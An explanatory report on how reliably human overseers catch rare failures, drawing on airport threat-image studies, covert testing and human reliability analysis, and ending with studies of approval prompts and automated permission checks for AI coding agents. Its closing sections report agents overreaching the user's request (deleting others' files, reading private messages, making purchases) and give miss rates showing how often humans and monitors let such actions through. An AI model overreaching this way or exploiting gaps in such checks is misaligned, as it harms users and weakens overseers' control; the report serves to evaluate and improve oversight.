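A screener who catches 85 of 100 planted threats may be better than a colleague who catches 80, or may just have had easier images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so a reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is luck. The usual advice from psychological testing, cited by Buser and colleagues, is to require at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, which include sending someone for retraining.

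Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of TIP scores using 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They split each screener's images into two random halves and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test gets longer. If a score has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

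kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. To raise reliability from 0.7 to 0.8, k must be (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.71, so a screener needs about 171 images. Reaching 0.9 requires about 386 images.

Screeners see hundreds of planted images in six months, but many overseers handle far fewer cases. For someone who meets one planted failure every two working days, and works 230 days a year, it would take this long:

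| Reliability | Planted failures needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 171 | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 386 | 3 years and 4 months |

By then the employer may have replaced the machine, or the overseer may have left.

Telling overseers apart takes less time if they differ a lot. Suppose an employer only wants to separate people who catch 80% of failures from people who catch 60%, and sets a pass mark of 36 out of 50 planted failures. About 6% of the better overseers would fail by chance, and about 5% of the worse ones would pass. Planting 50 failures at the same rate would take about five months, while waiting for 50 real failures at one a year would take 50 years.

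A score based on a single month is much less trustworthy. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 planted images every six months, or about 58 a month. If reliability is 0.7 for 100 images, the formula gives only 0.57 for 58. If American officers see planted images about as often, many of those who fall below the monthly target will have been unlucky. An extra training session does them little harm, but dismissing someone on this evidence would be unfair.

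Planted failures must also be hard enough to tell overseers apart. Over the four years, the airport's average hit rate rose above 90%, and screeners' scores bunched together near the top. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. Reaching 0.9 in those last six months would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had already found more consistent individual scores among screeners given harder images. They correlated screeners' hit rates on odd days with their hit rates on even days. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, who caught nearly all of the planted images, the correlation was only 0.33 even with seven months of data. Among 74 hold-baggage screeners, who had harder images, it was 0.70 after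 one month and above 0.9 after six. The two groups also used different versions of the system, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A high hit rate may not reflect skill alone. The airport's screeners may have improved partly by getting used to the same images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so most stayed in use for a long time, and the researchers couldn't separate familiarity from skill.

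### Do the scores predict who would catch a real threat?

In a covert test, someone tries to get a real prohibited item past screeners who don't know about the test. Buser and colleagues compared scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport, in which people hid guns, knives, bombs and other items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items.

Screeners who scored better on planted images also did better on the covert tests. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the hidden item, after adjustment for item type, test difficulty, checkpoint and X-ray machine. If an average screener finds 79% of hidden items, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85%, while one a standard deviation below would find about 72% and miss nearly twice as many as the stronger screener.

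This is good evidence that planted images measure something real, but it comes from one airport. The scores also included images from up to six months after each covert test, so they weren't strictly predictions. In an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, the two measures correlated at 0.31 in one dataset and showed no correlation in another.

The hit rate on planted images may overstate the share of real threats that a screener would catch. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items in covert tests. One reason could be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some had visible signs that software made them, such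 as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Others showed a situation that no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Of the images with a threat inside a bag or suitcase, 8% looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray. An object is easier to place convincingly in a crowded bag, where nobody can tell from the X-ray what lies above or below it.

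A fake-looking image isn't necessarily easier to catch. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with many more that contained no threat. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, but those at an odd angle to everything around them were, probably because a tilted object stands out. Only about a sixth of the planted images had these odd angles, and the researchers estimated that removing them would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

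Simple bags inflated the scores much more. When the researchers left out images with little clutter, the hit rate was about 10 percentage points lower. An attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the lower figure is likely closer to the rate at which screeners would catch a real threat. The researchers recommend planting more threats in complicated bags while still planting some in simple ones, so that screeners don't stop checking those.

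The 10 points are a warning to anyone who plants failures in other kinds of work. Even planted failures that look authentic could give an employer a misleading score if they are in the wrong places. Basing them on real incidents and near misses would help, as would putting them in the long or confusing cases where real failures tend to go unnoticed.

### A high score can mean too many alarms

The hit rate alone can't distinguish a skilled screener from one who is quick to stop bags. Two screeners could have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.5, but one wrongly stops 2% of harmless bags and catches 67% of threats, while the other wrongly stops 15% and catches 93%. The second would look far better on the record of planted images, although both are equally good at telling threats from harmless bags.

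Differences of this size are realistic. Among the cabin-baggage screeners in the 2005 study, the rate of alarms without a planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that not all of these are false alarms, because finding a real weapon is recorded the same way as stopping a harmless bag. Buser and colleagues add that many alarms are for things like large bottles of liquid, which screeners are supposed to stop.

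Employers can measure false alarms in hold-baggage screening because the screeners usually work out of sight of the luggage. The system can therefore show them complete stored pictures of bags that aren't there, including harmless ones. Any alarm on a harmless picture is a false alarm, so the employer can calculate d′. Other employers could do the same by mixing in cases that experts have checked and found to be normal.

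Overseers may also learn to recognise the test instead of the failure. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an observational study in which screeners spotted some planted images because they looked artificial. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to learn to spot the fakes. The airport's 88% hit rate is somewhat reassuring, because screeners couldn't have reached it by relying on odd angles, which appear in only a sixth of the images. But screeners may use other clues that the researchers didn't identify.

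The best defence is to send planted failures through the same channel as real cases, at unpredictable times, and to retire each one before people remember it. Overseers can know, as the screeners did, that some cases are planted without knowing which ones. If the employer kept the whole scheme secret, it would risk losing their trust.

### Do planted failures keep people alert?

Many attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove this low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that adding more targets worked better in four experiments with students, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

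In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student did one block of 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with the same mix plus 50 extra trials. For some students, the extra trials all contained a T and were scattered through the block. For others, the extra trials came in a single run halfway through, and half of them contained a T. After each extra trial, the program showed students whether there had been a T and circled any that was there.

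The researchers counted only the ordinary trials. Students found more targets in the block with extra trials, however the program had arranged those trials, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. Students also searched longer before deciding there was no target, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to other targets. 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied the mix of planted Ts and Os. The more often they planted a letter, the more the students' hit rate for that letter improved. When every planted target was a T, students became no better at finding an O, and vice versa.

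The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students to find out why. Four in five planted targets were one letter and the rest were the other. Overall, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at items that resembled the more common planted letter, such as Qs when it was an O. They also had fewer misses in which their eyes never landed on the target, though they didn't look at more items before giving up.

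Planted failures can therefore direct attention to the wrong place. If an employer always plants the same kind of failure, overseers will look for that kind and may miss an unfamiliar one as easily as before. As in training, the remedy is to plant every kind of failure that the machine is known to produce.

That may be impractical in real work, where failures vary more than two letters do. Becker and colleagues point out that people can also search by category, so a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make them better at finding weapons in general, although the researchers didn't test this.

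The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the feedback was necessary. Hit rates for the more frequently planted letter rose even without feedback, which suggests that the students mainly responded to seeing more targets. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it found 75% of the targets, compared with 68% for the other group. But these averages include the block with no planted targets, in which nobody got feedback, and the improvement from one block to the other wasn't reliably larger with feedback. The better argument for feedback is that it tells people about the planted targets they missed, which otherwise can't change what they expect. Students who got no feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets.

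### Would it work at realistic rates?

Becker's planted trials made up between a sixth and a quarter of the trials in their block. Airports plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, and few employers would accept making a quarter of the work artificial. None of the four experiments shows how much benefit remains when only 2% of trials are planted.

In theory, the attentive observer described earlier, with a d′ of 3, catches only 6% of failures when they occur once in 10,000 cases. If the employer planted failures in another 2% of cases, and the observer couldn't tell them from real ones, the best cut-off would be much lower and the hit rate would rise to 58%. The drawbacks would be about 26 false alarms in every 10,000 cases, up from almost none, and the 200 planted failures themselves.

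Real people would probably gain less, because they shift their criterion only part of the way when targets become rare. The calculation also assumes that planted failures look like real ones. Still, raising the share of failures from one in 10,000 to one in 50 makes such a large difference in the model that even part of that effect would be valuable.

Evidence from real airports is encouraging but thin. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Airports that adopt a new system may differ from the others in training or management, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would be. Employers could run an experiment by planting failures for randomly chosen teams, then comparing those teams with the rest on a few covert tests.

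If planting failures changes what people expect, it also changes what their score means. Suppose overseers catch 85% of planted failures when about one case in 50 is a failure. An employer can't assume the same rate at a site that plants none, or after the planting stops. Employers therefore shouldn't plant failures for a month, record a good result and then stop.

### When a test looks real, or a real failure looks like a test

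At New Orleans airport, TSA officer Derrick Williams saw a rifle on the X-ray screen and assumed the system had planted it as a test. He called a supervisor after discovering that it was real. The bag also held 163 rounds of ammunition, according to TSA's *This Isn’t a Threat Image Projection (TIP); Stay Vigilant* (2023). In TSA's *Improperly packaged, artfully concealed items discovered at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2022), another officer describes a similar reaction to bullets hidden in a hollowed-out bar of soap.

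Overseers can reasonably assume that a failure they notice is a test. If an employer plants failures in 2% of cases and the machine really fails in one case out of 10,000, overseers meet 200 planted failures for each real one, so that assumption will be right more than 99% of the time. Planting failures makes overseers better at noticing failures, but it also gives them a good reason not to take those failures seriously.

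Airports mostly avoid this problem because screeners first respond the same way to real and planted threats. Williams didn't have to decide whether the rifle was real before acting. The system reveals whether a threat was planted only after the screener presses the button. Any employer who plants failures needs a similar rule, with no penalty for treating a test as real.

Mistaking a planted failure for a real one can also be disruptive. In 2002, officials partly evacuated two terminals at Los Angeles International Airport after a screener took a planted gun for a real one. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* reported that 15 flights were delayed. In Atlanta in 2006, a screener who saw what looked like a bomb did press the button, but a software fault kept the system from identifying the image as a test. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours,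 AviationPros reported. The people who decide whether to evacuate therefore need a way to check whether a failure was planted that doesn't depend on the overseer's screen.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may also wrongly conclude that a bag is safe once the system reports that no threat was planted. The message means only that the software didn't plant one, and its wording should make that clear.

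These precautions work best for approvers, because the employer can cancel a planted case before it has any effect. Planting failures is much harder for a continuous watcher whose response takes effect at once. A false reading on a working reactor's panel might lead an operator to shut the reactor down needlessly, or to distrust a real reading later. An artificial pedestrian on a safety driver's windscreen could cause a crash. Such jobs need simulators, or tests in which the correct response does no harm.

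### Covert tests and lifeguard drills

A swimming pool manager can run this kind of test by sinking a dummy without warning and timing how long the lifeguard takes to reach it. The drill tests more than detection, because the lifeguard also has to recognise the problem, decide to act and carry out the rescue. But it takes the lifeguard's attention away from real swimmers, so someone else has to watch the pool during the drill. A manager can't run it several times an hour, as airports can with planted images.

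Covert tests at airports have the same strength. A screener may correctly stop a bag, but a colleague may then search it by hand and miss the weapon. Planted images can't reveal this, since nobody searches a bag for a threat that exists only on the screen. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) notes that some covert tests also fail because the equipment, rather than a person, misses the item. An employer who wants to know whether a dangerous item would get through should therefore run covert tests, even if scores on planted images are excellent.

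Covert tests provide much less information about each person. Screeners in the European study averaged only 2.5 covert tests each over four years. A screener who finds 79% of hidden items has a 49% chance of passing three tests in a row, and one who finds 60% has a 22% chance, so three passes are weak evidence of which kind a screener is. For the airport as a whole, nearly 1,200 tests are enough to estimate the hit rate to within about two or three percentage points, at least for the items and hiding places that the testers used.

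According to GAO, a TSA officer who fails even one of these tests must nevertheless stop doing that part of the job immediately and complete extra training before returning to it. This is defensible as a precaution, since the officer has just let a dangerous item through, but a single failure is weak evidence that the officer is worse than the rest. Even someone who finds 90% of hidden items has a 27% chance of failing at least one of three tests.

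Failures across many airports are more informative. In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security sent auditors with no special training to try to get prohibited items through security at eight airports. The figures are secret, but DHS OIG (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling". The TSA responded by giving its whole screening workforce an eight-hour course on current threats, the purpose of each procedure and the limits of the equipment. Retraining everyone makes more sense than retraining only the officers who happened to be on duty during the tests.

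Covert tests are useful only if screeners don't know they are being tested. Screeners may recognise a tester they have seen before, or hear about a test from a colleague at the next checkpoint. GAO reported in 2016 that the TSA had found the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable. Some airports had also failed to report their test data. In 2019, GAO recommended that the TSA examine what might affect the secrecy and consistency of tests run by its officials at airports, according to HSToday.

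Even though a computer automatically records scores on planted images, GAO found gaps in the TSA's national database of these scores, caused by incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. As a result, the TSA couldn't make full use of the scores to improve training. The TSA has since fixed the problem.

An employer can check whether overseers can spot its covert tests by having outsiders run some of them. If overseers pass 95% of the tests run by local managers but only 70% of equally difficult tests run by outsiders, they have probably learned to recognise the managers' tests.

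## How much protection can a human overseer be credited with?

Engineers who design a chemical plant or a reactor estimate how often it could have a serious accident. To do this, they need a failure probability for every safeguard, including any person who serves as one. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating the probability that a person will fail. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course run by the NRC, traces the work to 1950s studies of human error in aircraft weapons systems at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory.

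### Putting a number on a person

The best-known method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983). An analyst breaks a job into small tasks, such as reading a meter, responding to an alarm or checking a colleague's work, and looks up an error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience, and combines the results.

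SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, starts with a 1% chance that an operator will fail to diagnose a problem. The analyst multiplies this by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and the quality of the displays. The time available makes the most difference:

| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | – | 100% |
| Barely adequate (about two-thirds of the normal time) | 10 | 10% |
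| Normal | 1 | 1% |
| Up to twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| More than twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01% |

High stress doubles the chance of failure, so an operator under high stress who has barely enough time to work out what an alarm means has a 20% chance of failing (0.01 × 10 × 2). Poor displays would multiply this by another ten, giving 200%, which is impossible. The method therefore applies a correction when several conditions are bad, which lowers the result to 67%.

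The chance of failure falls by a factor of 1,000 as the time available goes from barely adequate to very generous, and by a factor of 20 as training goes from poor to excellent. If these multipliers are even roughly right, an employer may gain more by giving overseers more time than by training them better. An overseer who has no time to respond gets no credit. In the Tempe crash, for example, the alert came too late for even the most skilled driver.

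Analysts credit people who check others' work with modest protection. They generally assume that extra staff who arrive during a reactor emergency will fail to correct the crew's mistake one time in ten, according to *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026).

For human tasks in general, Kelly and Boring put ordinary performance at one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. They warn that regulation tempts people to push these error rates lower than is realistic.

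### The factor of ten

The chemical and oil industries often use a cruder rule. They usually credit an operator who responds to an alarm with reducing the risk of an accident by no more than a factor of ten. If a tank would otherwise overflow once every ten years, they assume that the alarm and the operator together reduce this to once every 100 years at best.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts alarms credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten in a special class. These alarms need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary alarms. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet a stricter engineering standard. According to EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, the whole safety function, including the operator's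 part, must then fail less than 10% of the time on average.

Protection depends on a chain of steps in which a sensor detects the problem, an alarm sounds, the operator responds, and a device such as a valve carries out the response. Suppose the sensor and alarm together fail 2% of the time, the operator 5% and the valve 3%. The whole chain then works 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 90.3%, of the time and fails 9.7% of the time. With these sensor, alarm and valve failure rates, the operator has to respond correctly about 95% of the time for the chain to reduce risk by a factor of ten.

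Better equipment helps only up to a point. ISA (2016), an association of automation engineers, describes a long-running debate over whether separate sensors, a dedicated alarm panel and a highly certified control system would justify crediting the operator with more protection. Many designers are uncomfortable with this, and they have good reason to be, because if the operator fails 5% of the time, even perfect equipment can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 20.

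An alarm can be credited as protection only if it does not depend on the thing that has failed. For example, if a stuck level sensor causes a tank to overflow, an alarm connected to the same sensor will stay silent. Somebody must also be present to hear the alarm, know what to do, and have time to do it before harm occurs. The company has to keep testing both the alarm and the human response, because a safeguard that sits idle for years can break without anyone noticing.

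Companies don't always check these conditions. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (Logerot, 2022) asks whether companies that claim the credit do enough to ensure the response succeeds 90% of the time. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, Stack and Delanoy report from Dow Chemical that safety teams often struggle to judge whether they are giving an operator the right credit.

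A human operator can still be useful where automatic shutdown is possible. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down the plant unnecessarily. This matters most when failures are rare, because nearly all alarms will be false.

An employer can apply the factor of ten to someone who responds to alarms about an AI system only if the alarms are good enough. If an automatic monitor catches 80% of the system's failures, even a perfect responder reduces the number that get through by only a factor of five. The rule doesn't cover people who have to notice failures without an alarm, as most approvers and continuous watchers do.

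### Why two checkers are worth less than they seem

Adding a second checker is an obvious way to reduce undetected failures by more than a factor of ten. If each checker misses 10% of failures, multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% will get past both. This is correct only if the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss the failures that the first one missed.

In practice, some failures are harder to spot than others. Suppose one failure in ten is hard, and each checker misses 73% of the hard ones and 3% of the easy ones, which comes to 10% overall. The share that both miss is:

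0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 5.4%

The second checker therefore misses 54% of what the first missed, even if the two never speak to each other. The figure could be higher if the second knows that the first approved the case.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook has formulas for this, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. In the formulas, k is the share of failures that the second checker would miss if the two were independent. If both checkers miss 10% on their own, the results are:

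| Dependence | Formula | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Share of all failures that both miss | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% | 100 times |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 69 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 23% | 2.3% | 44 times |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 18 times |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10 times |

A second checker's skill can't make up for high dependence on the first. A second checker who would miss only 1% of failures alone still misses 50.5% of those the first missed if dependence is high, while one who would miss 20% alone misses 24% of them if dependence is low. An employer choosing a second checker should therefore care more about whether that person works differently from the first than about how skilled that person is.

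According to Thornsbury and colleagues, two actions are more independent when the crew or shift changes between them or when they have different goals. Hiding the first overseer's decision from the second would also help. If two people each miss 10% of false matches, the EU's two-person rule for remote identification could reduce errors by a factor of 100 if they decide independently, but by a factor of only 18 if they don't.

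Asking the same person to check twice has a similar problem. In the handbook's tables for daily inspection rounds, the chance that an inspector notices something wrong declines on successive days.

Adding more checkers doesn't eliminate the risk. If six checkers each missed 10% of failures independently, together they would miss one in a million. But a single cause, such as a misleading summary that they all read, could defeat all six. Nuclear analysts therefore set a minimum probability that a whole series of human actions will fail. Thornsbury and colleagues describe a method published in 2025 that also looks for specific shared causes, such as a crew misjudging which problem is most urgent. They recommend a probability of one in 2,000 for that cause when the crew has less than an hour, and one in 20,000 when it has longer.

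The second checker can also be an AI system. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents rather than a safety case for a particular system, considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors were independent, 6% of hazards would get past both. The handbook's formula for high dependence gives 13%. The paper argues that people and AI systems make different kinds of errors, which would favour the lower figure. That argument is most convincing when the person decides before seeing the AI system's answer, because some students in Bahner's experiment followed an automated aid even after seeing proof that it was wrong.

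### How many tests does a claim need?

An employer can test overseers instead of looking up their error rates. Someone with a miss rate of m gets through n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the employer needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For a miss rate of 10%, this gives 28.4, so the employer needs 29 tests. The table also shows how many tests the employer needs if it allows one miss, and how long the tests without a miss would take for someone who meets one planted failure every two working days:

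| Claim about the miss rate | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss | Time needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 3 months |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 2 years and 7 months |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 26 years |

Testing can therefore justify crediting one overseer with a tenfold reduction in risk, but justifying a hundredfold reduction takes years unless the employer plants failures much more often. Reliably comparing overseers is a separate task that requires 100 to 386 planted failures.

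Many good overseers would fail the shorter test, because someone who misses 5% of failures has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. An employer should decide in advance how many misses to allow. If the employer extends the test after each miss until the result looks good, the stated confidence level will be wrong.

Testing many people raises the chance that someone passes by luck. An overseer who misses 10% of failures has about a 5% chance of passing, so if 20 such people take the test, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. Their employer therefore can't claim 95% confidence in each person who passed.

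The tests must also resemble the real failures and differ from one another. Showing someone the same planted failure 29 times is closer to one test than to 29. A perfect score on easy cases is weak evidence of performance on hard ones, as the airport studies showed. Tests also can't support a claim about a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant, however many are run.

An employer can measure the dependence between two checkers by having them separately judge the same 300 planted failures. If each misses 10%, the first will miss about 30. The second should miss about three of those 30 if the two are independent, and 16 or 17 if dependence is high. That difference is large enough to show which formula applies. To measure the effect of seeing a colleague's decision, the employer would have to show the second checker the first one's decisions during the test.

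### How far to trust the numbers

The evidence behind the handbook is thin. Its sources include nuclear plants, simulators, industrial and military records, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities should be adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants.

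The dependence formulas have even less support. Yang and Park point out that the percentages in them had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park have begun to test the formulas with student operators on a reactor simulator. They used students because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. In eight examples, the estimated degree of dependence between two actions ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with the handbook's 50% for high dependence. Each estimate came from at most 16 students, and in every example at least one student failed both actions, so the examples can't show how strong dependence usually is. In a preliminary analysis, dependence was lower when the two actions were different types of task or used different parts of the display.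 This fits the advice to have the second checker work differently.

Two analysts can also reach different estimates for the same job, because they have to judge how stressful it is or how good the displays are. HSE warns that human reliability assessment needs experts and is prone to user error, and its guidance on alarms doesn't specify what reliability to assign to an operator.

The handbook's tasks are also very different from reviewing AI output. Its tables cover meters, valves and written procedures, where the correct action is usually clear. A reviewer of AI-written code may have no such standard. SPAR-H's starting failure rate of 1% would be very optimistic for this work, judging by the much higher miss rates in the experiments on rare targets and automated aids. Professionals may do better, but a company that claims a 1% miss rate in a safety case (a structured argument that a system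 is safe enough for a particular use) should have to show that its own reviewers achieve it.

Kelly and Boring describe a first step that takes little work. Before analysing a human action in detail, analysts give it a deliberately high failure probability, such as 50%, and check whether the overall risk is still acceptable. A company could do the same for the people who oversee its AI system. If the system would be safe enough even if they missed half of its failures, their exact miss rate matters little. If it wouldn't be, the company needs to measure that rate or add safeguards that don't depend on the same people.

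## How well do people oversee AI agents that ask for approval?

The AI company Anthropic has measured how often people miss a dangerous action when an AI agent asks them to approve it. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default on several paid plans with an automated check called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment comparing the check with human approvers. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

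### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

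The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People also did worse on the commands that got past the check, catching 5% of them compared with 15% of the rest. If every command had needed approval from both the check and a person, 110 would still have got through, only six fewer than with the check alone.

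Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's hit rate stayed the same.

Since the commands were clearly dangerous, most of the testers who approved one probably hadn't read it properly. This is called approval fatigue, in which people who answer one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether a seventh of the testers were careful or all of them were careful a seventh of the time. The difference matters for hiring, because an employer could select careful people only in the first case.

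### Would people do better on their own code?

The testers had no files to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, but also has a deadline to meet. Anthropic was also defending a product change. Its article doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers rejected harmless ones, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity. The method may also have favoured the check, because inserted commands are unlikely to fit the user's request, and the check is partly a test of that fit.

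The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report randomizing session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who click through quickly may be more likely than careful ones to reach their fiftieth prompt, which would lower the later figure even if nobody's attention had declined. The vigilance decrement could also have contributed, as could the low-prevalence effect after 50 harmless prompts in a row.

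These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular workplace, but they probably don't change the result of the comparison. Developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the check.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also leave out unflagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

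People did much better in a second experiment, under very different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people asked to approve actions one at a time blocked 60% of these overreaches.

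Part of the difference may come from prevalence, since unwanted actions made up 39% of the prompts. Yan also described every action in plain language, and people answered only 18 prompts. But the two hit rates measure different things. Someone who approves a $25 lounge pass may want one, whereas hardly anyone wants an agent to run a destructive command.

Survey evidence suggests that approving without reading is common outside the laboratory too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among those who didn't (67%).

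Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

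*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the 48% is probably too high. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

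### How good is the automated check?

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check skips file reads and edits inside the user's project, which the user can normally undo. For other actions, a fast AI model decides whether to block. If it would block an action, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve.

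In Anthropic's own tests, an early version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

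Independent researchers found far more misses when they made the user's wishes ambiguous on purpose. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling "my stale jobs" on a system that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that affected the wrong things. Some of these were file edits, which auto mode's check never examines. Among the actions it did examine, the check missed 70% of those that affected the wrong things and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

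Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The checks missed 13 of 24, 78 of 84 and 28 of 35 forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that nobody had stated, such as a rule against deleting a colleague's files. The researchers then added a sentence to each request giving its limits, and had the checks judge the same actions again, both with and without that sentence:

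| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

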